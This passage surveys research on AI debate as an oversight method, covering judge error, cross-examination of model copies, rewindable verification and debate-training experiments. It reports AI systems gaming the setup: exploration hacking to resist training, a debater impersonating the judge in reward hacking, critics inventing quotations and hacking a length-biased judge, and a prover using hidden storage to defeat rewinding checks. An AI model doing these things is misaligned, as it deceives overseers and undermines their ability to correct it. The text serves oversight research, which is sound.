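In Lechner and colleagues' framework, wrong verdicts can do more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary learning, because the debaters never see the true answers.

In one example, every question has the same true answer, either 0 or 1. Each debater makes one of two arguments, so each question has four possible exchanges. Three lead the judge to the true answer and one to the false answer, but the debaters don't know which exchange misleads the judge. Cooperating debaters can still work out the answer from the pattern of verdicts, and their expected number of mistakes stays below nine however long the game lasts.

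Now suppose that in a random third of the rounds, the judge announces the false answer regardless of the arguments. The judge then announces the true answer with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts carry no more information than coin flips, and the debaters are wrong half the time. They make 1.5 mistakes for every round in which the judge ignores the arguments.

Let d be the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without making random choices when every verdict is right. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d above 1, there is a game in which k wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to kd. They also prove that a randomized strategy keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd in any game with a finite d.

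If a learner is shown the answers and k of them are wrong, it makes about k mistakes plus a smaller term. Over a long period, its error rate approaches the share of wrong answers it was shown. Debaters may do much worse. If d is 20 and the unknown constant in the lower bound is 1, a judge that gets 1% of verdicts wrong would cause wrong answers in about 20% of rounds.

The lower bound shows that a low rate of wrong verdicts doesn't guarantee a similarly low rate of wrong answers. But it applies to specially constructed games and assumes the debaters cooperate, so it doesn't predict how much damage wrong verdicts would do when the debaters are language models trained as opponents.

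### Measuring the judge's errors

Liu et al. and Carro et al. measured how often judges answered the original question correctly, but for recursive debate, researchers need the error rate on the small questions left at the end. They could take arguments with known answers, split them as the protocol requires, and give judges only the final questions. They should count rejected true claims and accepted false claims separately, because the first error denies an honest debater a win and the second lets a dishonest debater go undetected.

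The deeper the argument, the more precisely the judge's error rate must be measured. In the three-level example, the loss rates of an honest and a lying Alice differed by 1.5 percentage points. Measuring a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 judgements, which is feasible. With ten levels, the difference is less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and no realistic test could measure an error rate that precisely.

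To distinguish random from systematic mistakes, the researchers could put each of 1,000 final questions to 50 judges. At a 2% error rate, 1,000 of the 50,000 answers would be wrong. If the mistakes are random and independent, an average of about one judge per question will be wrong, and majority voting would fix nearly every mistake. If they are systematic, all 50 judges might be wrong about the same 20 questions, and majority voting would fix none of the mistakes.

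The judge's error rate on ordinary questions could still understate the danger, because debaters would look for the questions that the judge gets wrong. Researchers would also have to train debaters to win, then measure the judge's error rate on the final questions those debaters reach. In the example with the papers, mistakes on 0.5% of the final questions were enough for a lie to win every time. A random sample of 1,000 final questions would include only about five that the judge gets wrong.

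Kovařík and Carey propose running the same debate in both speaking orders to see whether the result changes, which doesn't require known answers. In a feature debate between optimal players, the judge's error is at least half the difference between his final beliefs under the two orders. Final beliefs of 70% and 40% could therefore mean an error of at least 15 points. A judge who always favours cheerful claims might reach the same wrong verdict in both orders, so finding that kind of bias still requires questions with known answers.

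## Does debate need models that remember, or models that forget?

An honest debater can lose because of its own lapses as well as the judge's. The 2018 theorem avoids this by letting each debater see the whole transcript before it chooses a statement, so neither can forget what either side has said. Game theorists call this perfect recall. But some later protocols work better because they question copies of a debater that have forgotten part of the debate.

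### What perfect recall means

A player has perfect recall if, at every decision, it remembers every earlier decision it faced and what it chose. Game theorists define this with information sets, which are groups of positions that a player can't tell apart. Under perfect recall, if two positions are in the same information set, the player must have passed through the same earlier information sets and taken the same actions to reach each of them. A player with perfect recall can still lack information. For example, poker players can remember every bet they made, but they can't see their opponents' cards.

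Debate theorists build this assumption into their notation. In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice's message in round i is

a⁽ⁱ⁾ = A(x, a⁽¹⁾, b⁽¹⁾, …, a⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾, b⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾),

where x is the question and the other terms are all the earlier messages from both sides. The 2018 formula ∃x ∀y ∃z relies on the same assumption, because Alice's second statement, z, has to fit both her first statement and Bob's reply.

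### What a player loses by forgetting

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the well-known absent-minded driver puzzle. The driver passes three identical exits and scores 6 points for taking the third, and nothing otherwise. A driver who remembers how many exits she has passed always scores 6. One who can't remember has to follow the same rule at every exit. If she always leaves, she takes the first exit, and if she always continues, she misses all three. Her best rule is to continue with probability 2/3, which gets her off at the third exit 4 times in 27, for an average of 0.89 points. A player acting alone with perfect recall never needs to randomise.

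Forgetting also makes good strategies harder to find. When both players have perfect recall, a computer can solve a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023), the problem becomes NP-hard if even one player has imperfect recall.

A game may have no equilibrium if a player forgets her earlier choices. In another example from the 2024 paper, a footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before she kicks, when she has forgotten her first choice. She gets a proper shot only if the two choices match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will dive that way, but if she picks at random each time, her choices clash half the time. Against a goalkeeper who dives at random, she could raise her average score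 from 0 to 1 by always choosing the same side, so no pair of strategies is stable. Using a single coin toss for both choices would restore an equilibrium, but she would have to remember the result.

These results mean that a developer who adds forgetful copies to the game can no longer assume that training has an equilibrium to reach. They don't invalidate debate theorems that give the honest debater an explicit winning strategy. Even with perfect recall, the tree of possible debates between language models is far too large to solve directly.

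An AI system can act as if it forgets even when its memory works. Tewolde and colleagues point out that several copies of one system can act like a single forgetful player, because one copy doesn't know what another has just learned. Some debate protocols create this situation on purpose.

### Questioning a copy that hasn't heard the challenge

Cross-examination came out of debates between people at OpenAI in 2019. Dishonest debaters kept exploiting ambiguous words (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). Suppose Alice falsely claims that a drug helps cancer patients live longer. She argues that most patients improved, and that patients who improve live longer. The first statement is true if "improved" means that patients felt better, and the second if it means that their tumours shrank. Whichever statement Bob challenges, Alice says she meant the definition that makes it true.

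Under cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice what "improved" means. The copy has the memory that Alice had just after making her argument, so it doesn't know which statement Bob will attack. If it says that patients felt better, Bob attacks the second statement. Alice must then defend a false claim or contradict her copy, and Bob can quote the contradiction to the judge. An honest Alice has one meaning in mind throughout, so her copies can agree without communicating.

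Barnes and colleagues limited each question and answer to 200 characters. The exchange took place outside the main debate, so the judge read only what a debater quoted. People can't be copied, so they approximated the rule with teams of two. They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but didn't say by how much.

### How separate copies raise the limit to NEXP

With all-powerful debaters, cross-examination extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. Every "yes" answer to a question in NEXP has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may be far too long to write down.

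Suppose Alice claims that a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points have the same colour. A short program specifies which points are connected. Bob names two connected points, and the judge asks Alice for their colours. If she remembers her first answer, she can always give a different colour for the second point, even if no valid colouring exists.

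Now suppose the judge asks one copy of Alice about the first point and another copy about the second, and neither copy knows the other's question. Since the copies are identical, their answers come from one fixed colouring. If no valid colouring exists, at least one connected pair must have the same colour. Bob has unlimited time, so he can question copies of Alice until he finds such a pair.

*Weak HCH accesses EXP* ranks AI supervision proposals by the hardest class of questions each can settle. It places debate with cross-examination above ordinary debate and above four other proposals that reach EXP, a class between PSPACE and NEXP. The ranking is little help in predicting which proposal would work best with real models, because no real model in Bob's role could search 2¹⁰⁰ points.

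Doubly-efficient debate uses cross-examination with more realistic computing limits. Alice writes out the computation, Bob names one faulty step, and the judge looks up only the entries needed to check it. In the halving debate, Alice instead states the computer's full memory at each midpoint. For a computation with about a billion steps, a million bits of memory and 1,000-bit questions to people, the judge performs about 30 million operations in the halving debate and 30,000 in doubly-efficient debate, ignoring constant factors.

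When human answers vary, the protocol also needs separate copies to supply the two random numbers it adds together. If Bob knew that Alice's number was 0.7, he could choose 0.3 and make the fractional part of their sum 0, which always counts as "yes". Each number therefore comes from a copy that hasn't seen the other number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a developer can create a separate copy by querying the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context.

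Prover-estimator debate dropped both counterarguments and cross-examination. AISI lists restoring them, without losing the protocol's protection against obfuscated arguments, as an open problem.

### Restoring a saved state

In the rewindable proofs that Guan and colleagues introduced in October 2026, a verifier uses forgetting to check a single AI, the prover, without an opponent. The verifier saves the prover's state, as a player saves a video game, and returns to it before each question. The method applies to robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. In simplified form, it works as follows:

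1. The prover carries out the computation and records every human answer it used, along with the intermediate results.
2. It encodes this record so that any two different records would differ in many places, but doesn't send it.
3. The verifier saves the prover's state.
4. Whenever the verifier wants to read one entry of the encoded record, it restores that state and asks for the entry.
5. By reading a few entries, the verifier checks that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
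6. It picks about 1.8/ε human answers at random from the record and checks them with the human oracle.

The prover never learns what else the verifier has asked, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. Its answers therefore form a fixed record, even though it never sends one. Earlier single-prover protocols used a cryptographic fingerprint for this purpose. Rewinding needs no cryptography, so the guarantee covers provers with unlimited computing power. With ε at 1%, the verifier checks 180 human answers, and a false result passes at most one time in three. Five runs reduce that chance to less than 1%.

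Rewinding also works better than simply checking with a second copy. Suppose a proof involves 20 questions, and the verifier repeats a random one to a separate copy. If the first copy gave one inconsistent answer, the verifier has a 1 in 20 chance of catching it. Guan and colleagues prove that, for 20 questions, this method's error is at most about 97% per run. Reducing that limit below 1% would take 136 runs, compared with five for rewinding.

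### The rewinding experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested how many resources their method needs on a task based on the 2018 MNIST experiment. They replaced human judgement with a classifier that, like the 2018 judge, identifies a digit from six of its pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many random selections of pixels from one image and returned whether most of its answers matched a given digit.

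The researchers used 50 images and up to 67 million selections per image. They set the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. The table gives medians, with times as multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

| Selections of pixels | Classifier answers checked | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46× | 117× |
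| 1.0 million | 76 | 4.0× | 65× |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39× | 59× |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 0.12× | 59× |

The number of answers checked barely changed as the computation grew. At the largest size, the full computation consulted the classifier about 840,000 times as often as the verifier did. Below about seven million selections, the verifier would have finished sooner by running the computation itself, but this was because the classifier's answers were stored and looking them up took almost no time. If each answer required a person or a large model, rewinding would save the verifier time at much smaller sizes.

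The task didn't need a prover, since the verifier could have estimated the majority itself by checking about as many random selections. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they selected images for which the computation was robust. The experiment shows that the method can require little computation from the verifier, but not that research tasks are robust enough for it or that it would catch a language model trying to cheat.

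They also compared rewinding with Flock, an advanced cryptographic proof system, on a computation that involved no human judgements. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster with rewinding, partly because it no longer had to compute a fingerprint.

### What counts as forgetting for an AI agent

The guarantee fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. A prover that can save a file could record each question and the answer it gave, then read the file after the verifier restores the prover's earlier state. It could then choose new answers to fit its earlier ones, as Alice did with the network when she remembered the first colour.

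To reset an agent with persistent memory, a developer would have to clear its chat window, restore its files and databases, and cut off any message board or website where it could leave notes. Guan and colleagues suggest running the prover in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole state the verifier can save. Cross-examination needs the same precautions, because copies that share a channel are no longer separate.

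The saved state must also include the random numbers the prover uses. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so even an honest model might describe a different record after each restart. Reusing the random numbers prevents this, much as the footballer could use one coin toss to decide both kicks. Guan and colleagues don't count the computation needed to save and restore the state, but a large model would have to copy its state before every question.

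The wording of a question can also leak information. If Bob words his question about "improved" differently depending on which statement he plans to attack, the copy can guess which one and choose its answer accordingly, so he has to use the same wording in both cases. But honest models also change their answers when the wording changes, so rephrasing a question could make an honest Alice look like a liar.

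Protocols that rely on memory have a different problem, which is that an honest debater can make mistakes. In the halving debate about primes, an honest Alice has to give correct counts for a hundred rounds. If she makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, she has only a 37% chance of finishing without one. Irving's remark that current models break down after a few turns suggests this is a serious obstacle. Alice can avoid the hundred rounds by writing out the computation at the start, but she could still make mistakes. To get all of 1,000 steps right 99% of the time, she can make only about one mistake in 100,000 steps.

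Cross-examination gives each copy less to read, which may reduce mistakes over long transcripts, but the copies then have to agree with one another. These works leave open how often language models would agree, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved their theorems without testing language models, and the prover in the MNIST experiment was ordinary software.

### Telling an honest slip from a lie

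The theorems assume that an honest debater never contradicts itself. Under the 2019 rules, Bob could ask copies of Alice the same question roughly ten times and show the judge whichever answer he liked. If 5% of an honest Alice's answers contradict her usual one, Bob has a 40% chance of getting at least one contradiction in ten tries. To keep that chance below 1%, the copies would have to give her usual answer about 99.9% of the time. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 answers without a contradiction.

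Counting contradictions is fairer than letting a single one decide the debate. The table below is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that a liar contradicts itself on 30% of questions, and shows how many questions a judge needs to tell the liar from an honest debater, identifying each correctly 99% of the time.

| Honest debater's contradiction rate | Chance of at least one contradiction in 10 questions | Questions needed to tell it from the liar |
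|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 25 |
| 5% | 40% | 44 |
| 10% | 65% | About 80 |
| 20% | 89% | About 400 |

Another remedy is to put each question to five copies and take the majority answer. If 5% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.12% of the time, so the chance of a contradiction in ten questions falls from 40% to about 1%. Majority voting doesn't help with a question so obscure that honest copies answer it inconsistently, so Bob would gain by asking such questions.

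However, measuring how often a model's copies agree can't identify a liar that chose its story in advance. Its copies might agree every time, while an honest but less reliable model occasionally contradicts itself. Cross-examination is still useful against this liar because the flaw in its story doesn't change, but Bob has to be able to find the flaw. If he can't, the argument is obfuscated, and questioning more copies won't help.

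A liar that adapts its story should leave a different pattern from a model that makes random slips, because the liar's answers change in the direction that helps it. Researchers could test this by pausing a debate after Alice's argument about the drug and continuing it with two groups of 100 copies of her. Bob would attack the first statement in one group and the second statement in the other, and every copy would then be asked what "improved" means. An honest model with a 5% rate of random slips should give its usual answer about 95 times in each group. If the share of unusual answers rose from 5% in one group to 20% in the other, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The new context alone could have changed the model's answer without any intent to deceive, but the judge still couldn't rely on its definitions.

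## Does training lead debaters to the honest strategy?

A language model learns its debating strategy through training. A developer has copies of the model debate, rewards them according to the verdicts, and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that would have increased the reward. The theorems describe an equilibrium in which Alice tells the truth. Training could settle at this equilibrium, but the theorems don't show that it will.

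### How training can miss an equilibrium

The existence of an equilibrium doesn't determine which way training moves when the debaters start somewhere else. Suppose Alice picks a number x, Bob picks a number y, and Bob pays Alice xy points. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players follow the gradient with a step size of 0.1, x becomes x + 0.1y and y becomes y − 0.1x. The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

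(x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²).

The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% at every step, so after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times further away than when they started. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. Other learning rules do converge in this game, so the outcome depends on the training method as well as the game's rules.

Training can also stall. Suppose Bob has one reply that always wins, and he tries it with a small probability p. He can only be rewarded for the reply when he tries it, and when p is small, each reward raises it only slightly. Under the simplest form of policy-gradient training, p grows at a rate proportional to p², so learning the reply takes time roughly proportional to 1/p. A reply he tries once in a million debates takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as one he tries once in a hundred. Equilibrium analysis leaves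 out this delay because a perfect player finds the winning reply however unlikely it was at the start.

Buhl and colleagues add that a model might be slow to learn debate because it may have difficulty turning patterns it picked up from many examples into explicit arguments.

### Dominant strategies and Stackelberg equilibria as training targets

Prover-estimator debate aims for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Bob gives his best response to Alice's strategy. In the earlier numerical example, Alice earned 1 point by being honest. Lying earned her 4 points if she alone knew which subclaim was false, but about 0 once Bob had adjusted his estimates to her strategy.

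Suppose that, partway through training, Bob has adjusted in a fraction f of debates. Lying earns Alice 4(1 − f) points on average, which is more than honesty earns until f reaches three quarters, so until then training pushes her towards lying. Bob may learn to counter her lie just as she moves to another one. A developer can reduce this problem by updating Bob many times for each update to Alice, but nobody knows how many updates a language model would need.

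A debater with a dominant strategy doesn't have to keep adapting to its opponent. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob performs a fixed calculation, so only Alice has to learn. If she has a stable argument and a reliable judge, honesty is her best strategy throughout training.

However, honesty can be the dominant strategy and still have too small an advantage for debaters to learn it. In the earlier example with a sensitivity of 4 and ten levels, a lying Alice may lose only about one debate in a million. Honesty would still have the higher expected reward, but training would almost never include a debate in which lying lost.

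### What no-regret learning guarantees

Game theory has general results about players who learn from repeated play. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, extended them to games with as many possible moves as there are sentences. They measure learning by external regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best single move would have earned if the player had used it in every round:

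regret = maxₖ Σₜ (reward for move k in round t) − Σₜ (reward earned in round t).

A player has no regret in the long run if their total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. When both players in a zero-sum game achieve this, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

In each round of the method, called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, the player adds random noise to the total reward each move would have earned so far, then chooses the move with the highest score. With N possible moves and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret over T rounds is at most a constant times √(T ln N). For statements of 1,000 bits, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but ln N is only about 693. If the unknown constant is 1, the average regret falls below 0.05 after about 277,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that limits internal regret, which is what a player could have gained by replacing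 every use of one move with another. Low internal regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, which is a useful guarantee for debates that aren't zero-sum.

These results assume that each player has an optimisation oracle, which instantly finds the best move against everything the opponent has done so far, with noise added. For a debater, this means finding the most persuasive of all possible statements. The theorem therefore assumes that the problem that makes training a debater difficult is already solved.

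The guarantee also applies to the average strategy across all rounds, but developers usually deploy the final model. Players can cycle around an equilibrium forever even as their average strategy approaches it. Regret is calculated from the judge's verdicts, so if a trick reliably fools the judge, a debater with low regret must do about as well as one who uses it.

In the theorem, each player makes a single choice, so in a debate with several turns, that choice must be a plan for replying to every statement the opponent could make. Even if statements are only 20 bits long, the plan must cover about a million of them, and ln N rises to about 14.5 million. Reaching the same average regret would take almost six billion rounds. Real training avoids listing plans by relying on the model to generalise from one debate to another, which the theorem doesn't cover.

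### Models that avoid what training would reward

A model could also cause the exploration problem from the debate safety case deliberately. If it can predict the effect of training, it could avoid a winning argument so that training never makes that argument more common. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The verdicts would stabilize and look like those of a game at equilibrium.

Buhl and colleagues list several ways to look for missed rewards, all untested as guarantees:

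- Sample a trusted model many times and keep its best attempts. If those attempts earn much more than the model in training, that model is probably missing something it could find.
- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Hold Alice fixed and continue training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

The last test depends on Bob making a real effort. If Bob is a copy of a model that avoids certain arguments, further training may not make Bob use them more often. An independently trained opponent would make the test stronger. Buhl and colleagues also point out that more exploration helps only if the reward is correct, because exploring against a biased judge can uncover more ways to fool it.

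In experiments with small models, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates both slowed the correction of deliberate underperformance.

### The first successful debate training

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. The first clear improvement came in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the 2024 study that used questions about stories the judge couldn't read. The debaters, versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then trained on debates against themselves. When two speeches defended the same answer, training made the model more likely to produce the one that left the judge more confident in that answer.

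The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers first trained on human verdicts. Without this training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. After the debaters were trained to win, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

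A further comparison suggests that refutation wasn't the main reason for debate's advantage. In "double consultancy", the judge read arguments for both answers, but neither consultant saw the other's arguments. This setup closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. However, more persuasive consultants still didn't make the judge more accurate.

The study couldn't show whether debaters learn to choose the truth, because the researchers assigned each debater an answer and one side had to defend the false one. Training in the study helped the side with the true answer more than the other side.

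### Debate training compared with ordinary AI feedback

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) let the debater choose its own answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's reward is another model's rating of its answers. RLAIF is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the rater's mistakes, so its reward rises while its answers get worse.

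The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In debate, one copy, Alice, wrote a solution and another, Bob, criticised it. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The judge was not trained. It could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own, slightly more than the debater could at the start of training, but the debater soon overtook it.

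The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress and to train a comparison model, not to reward Alice or Bob.

| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Software compares the answer with the correct one | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between AI feedback and training on known answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob, whereas without Bob it peaked and then fell as the reward continued to rise. On questions with no known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy is about to fall, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

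In the DeepMind experiment, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily without Bob but remained stable for much longer with him. In earlier experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate mostly failed to make weaker model judges more accurate. The DeepMind result suggests that debate can still be useful in training if it stops judges from becoming less accurate as debaters learn to exploit them.

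When Alice trained without an opponent, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained these comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, Alice still took mathematical shortcuts, but she didn't develop the same tricks.

### Is this an equilibrium?

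A stable win rate doesn't show that training has settled, because both debaters may be improving at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and Alice at about 40%, when her accuracy also levelled off. They found no clear sign that the debaters were cycling through the same strategies.

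This is evidence of a local equilibrium, where neither debater gains from small changes in strategy. It doesn't rule out a better strategy that neither has tried. Alice also remained less accurate than the model trained on known answers, and the researchers don't know why.

Bob didn't become honest in the everyday sense. He learned from the reward to attack correct solutions, even when he was instructed to confirm them. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. He pointed out steps Alice had skipped, and also quibbled over the wording of problems. This is consistent with the theorems, under which Alice will give true answers and Bob may use any tactic when she is right. But a developer who trains one model for both roles also teaches it to argue against correct answers.

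The researchers then instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and she reached roughly her usual peak accuracy. The same happened without Bob, so the recovery wasn't due to debate alone. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. Alice was following an instruction, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. A model that deliberately avoided right answers to resist training could be much harder to correct.

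### When the critic hacks the judge

The success of the main experiment depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticism, to 100 words in the run that the researchers examined most closely. In early experiments without a limit, his replies grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but they can prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

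Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment that had a similar design but a less encouraging result. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to debate mathematics problems before a weaker judge. Alice became more accurate, but Bob learned to win with spurious criticism, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this led the researchers to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the difference in results. But Kenton and colleagues' own debaters also hacked the judge when Bob had no word limit, so harder problems alone don't prevent judge hacking.

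Alice can become more accurate even while the judge gets worse. Suppose Bob persuades the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 98% of incorrect ones. The judge is then wrong about most correct solutions, but Alice still wins five times as often with a correct solution as with an incorrect one. Her incentive to be correct disappears only if Bob's tricks work equally well on both kinds of solution. Developers therefore need to measure how much more often correct solutions win than incorrect ones, as well as the judge's overall accuracy.

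The researchers made the judge much weaker by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. AI feedback alone led to rapid hacking. Debate slowed it, and letting Alice answer Bob's criticism slowed it further. With this extra turn, Alice was almost as accurate as in the ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Earlier experiments with untrained debaters had found almost no benefit from extra turns, so this is some evidence that their value appears during training. The debaters' behaviour was less reassuring, since Bob invented quotations and Alice replied in capital letters with accusations.

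The researchers separately tested whether Bob failed because he couldn't find mistakes or because he couldn't explain them. He learned to classify Alice's solutions well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Bob could therefore learn to recognise a wrong answer without learning to persuade the judge that it was wrong. The theorems deal with this difficulty by splitting the disagreement into smaller claims, which this experiment didn't do.

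It is also unclear how much Bob's training contributes. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob must learn alongside Alice because preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than AI feedback alone. They also cite a study that imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts, in which adding a critic improved accuracy but making the critic better at winning added little.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

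None of these experiments used the recursive protocols that theorists have proved results about, but Guan and Hou tried to train debaters in one of them, prover-estimator debate. The debaters, Alice and Bob, started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, then learned separately. In each debate, they argued over whether a proposed answer to a question about a long story was correct. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged the final subclaims.

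Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Bob learned after every iteration from his Brier score, the squared difference between the probability he gave and the truth. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Alice learned after every fifth iteration, from rewards for exposing Bob's errors and reaching correct answers. This schedule follows the logic of a Stackelberg game, since Bob can adapt before Alice changes again.

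Neither debater clearly improved. Bob's Brier score fluctuated throughout, and his accuracy stayed around 0.6. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates were close to 50% at every level even though he could read the story.

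Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory are structurally mismatched with the way gradient training works, and that the failure is not merely a matter of scale. The claim about scale is hard to accept because their own list of limitations includes small models, limited computing power and shallow debates. Their three model sizes are also too close together, and all too small, to show what a much more capable model would do.

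Alice may also have trained too little to show where longer training would lead. If she learned once every five iterations, she received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations. The largest model trained for 120 iterations, or 24 updates on the same schedule, which took four days. According to the abstract, the debaters converged to degenerate strategies. But Alice hardly changed, so the measurements are more consistent with a model that had not yet learned to play than with one that had learned to exploit the game.

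Bob's training also departed from the theorem. In the protocol, the only outside judgement he needs is the judge's ruling on the final subclaim, but Guan and Hou trained him on truth labels for the subclaims, supplied by the more capable models. This should have made his task easier, because the labels corrected him directly and he didn't have to infer his mistakes from lost points. He still failed to learn, which suggests that the models or the labels were inadequate, rather than that the game gave him the wrong incentives. Because Bob trained on labels instead of playing to win, the experiment couldn't test the zero-sum game that the theorem describes.

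The experiment also did not test obfuscated arguments, as Guan and Hou acknowledge. Its debates were too shallow, and none of its questions had deliberately hidden flaws. The result is still a useful warning that a recursive protocol needs models that can split a claim sensibly before training can improve their play. Guan and Hou propose checking the judge's reliability first, then collecting coherent subclaims and training Bob on them until his estimates improve. Both debaters would learn together only after that, and tests for obfuscation would come last.

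### What would confirm the theory's prediction

The DeepMind experiment comes closest to the result that theorists hope for. Alice chose her own answers, received no rewards based on the truth, and remained accurate for most of training. But the judge read her whole solution, which was not split into subclaims, so the experiment supports training with an adversarial critic more than it supports any of the recursive theorems.

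Researchers could test this directly by training both debaters under one of those protocols. The judge would rule only on the final subclaim, and the researchers would use the correct answers only for evaluation. The theory predicts that Alice's answers will be mostly true when neither debater can gain by changing its strategy, so researchers would have to measure accuracy and also search for better strategies. They could freeze Bob and train several new versions of Alice against him, then do the reverse. Some of the new versions should start out as skilled liars, in case ordinary training never explores lying.

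The size of the improvements these searches find indicates how often Alice could be giving false answers. Suppose each false answer earns her at least 1 point less than the truth would have. If no new strategy can raise her average by more than 0.05 points, she gives false answers to at most 5% of questions, because otherwise she could gain more by switching to the truth.

This test is feasible only for short debates. In prover-estimator debate, the reward for honesty shrinks as a share of the final stake with each additional round. With a ρ of 2 and two rounds, it is one eighth. Showing that Alice is wrong at most 5% of the time then requires measuring her average reward to within about 0.006 of the final stake. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 of the final stake, this takes about 25,000 debates. With ten rounds, it takes about 1.6 billion.

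High accuracy wouldn't be enough to confirm the theory, since an ordinary critic can also make a model more accurate. The theory makes more specific predictions about when training should fail. If Alice knows something about the flaw that Bob can't find out, lying should earn her rewards again. If only unstable arguments support her true claims, she should stop earning rewards for defending them. Researchers could train otherwise identical debaters under each of these conditions. If accuracy rose equally in all of them, something other than the theorem would have to explain the improvement.
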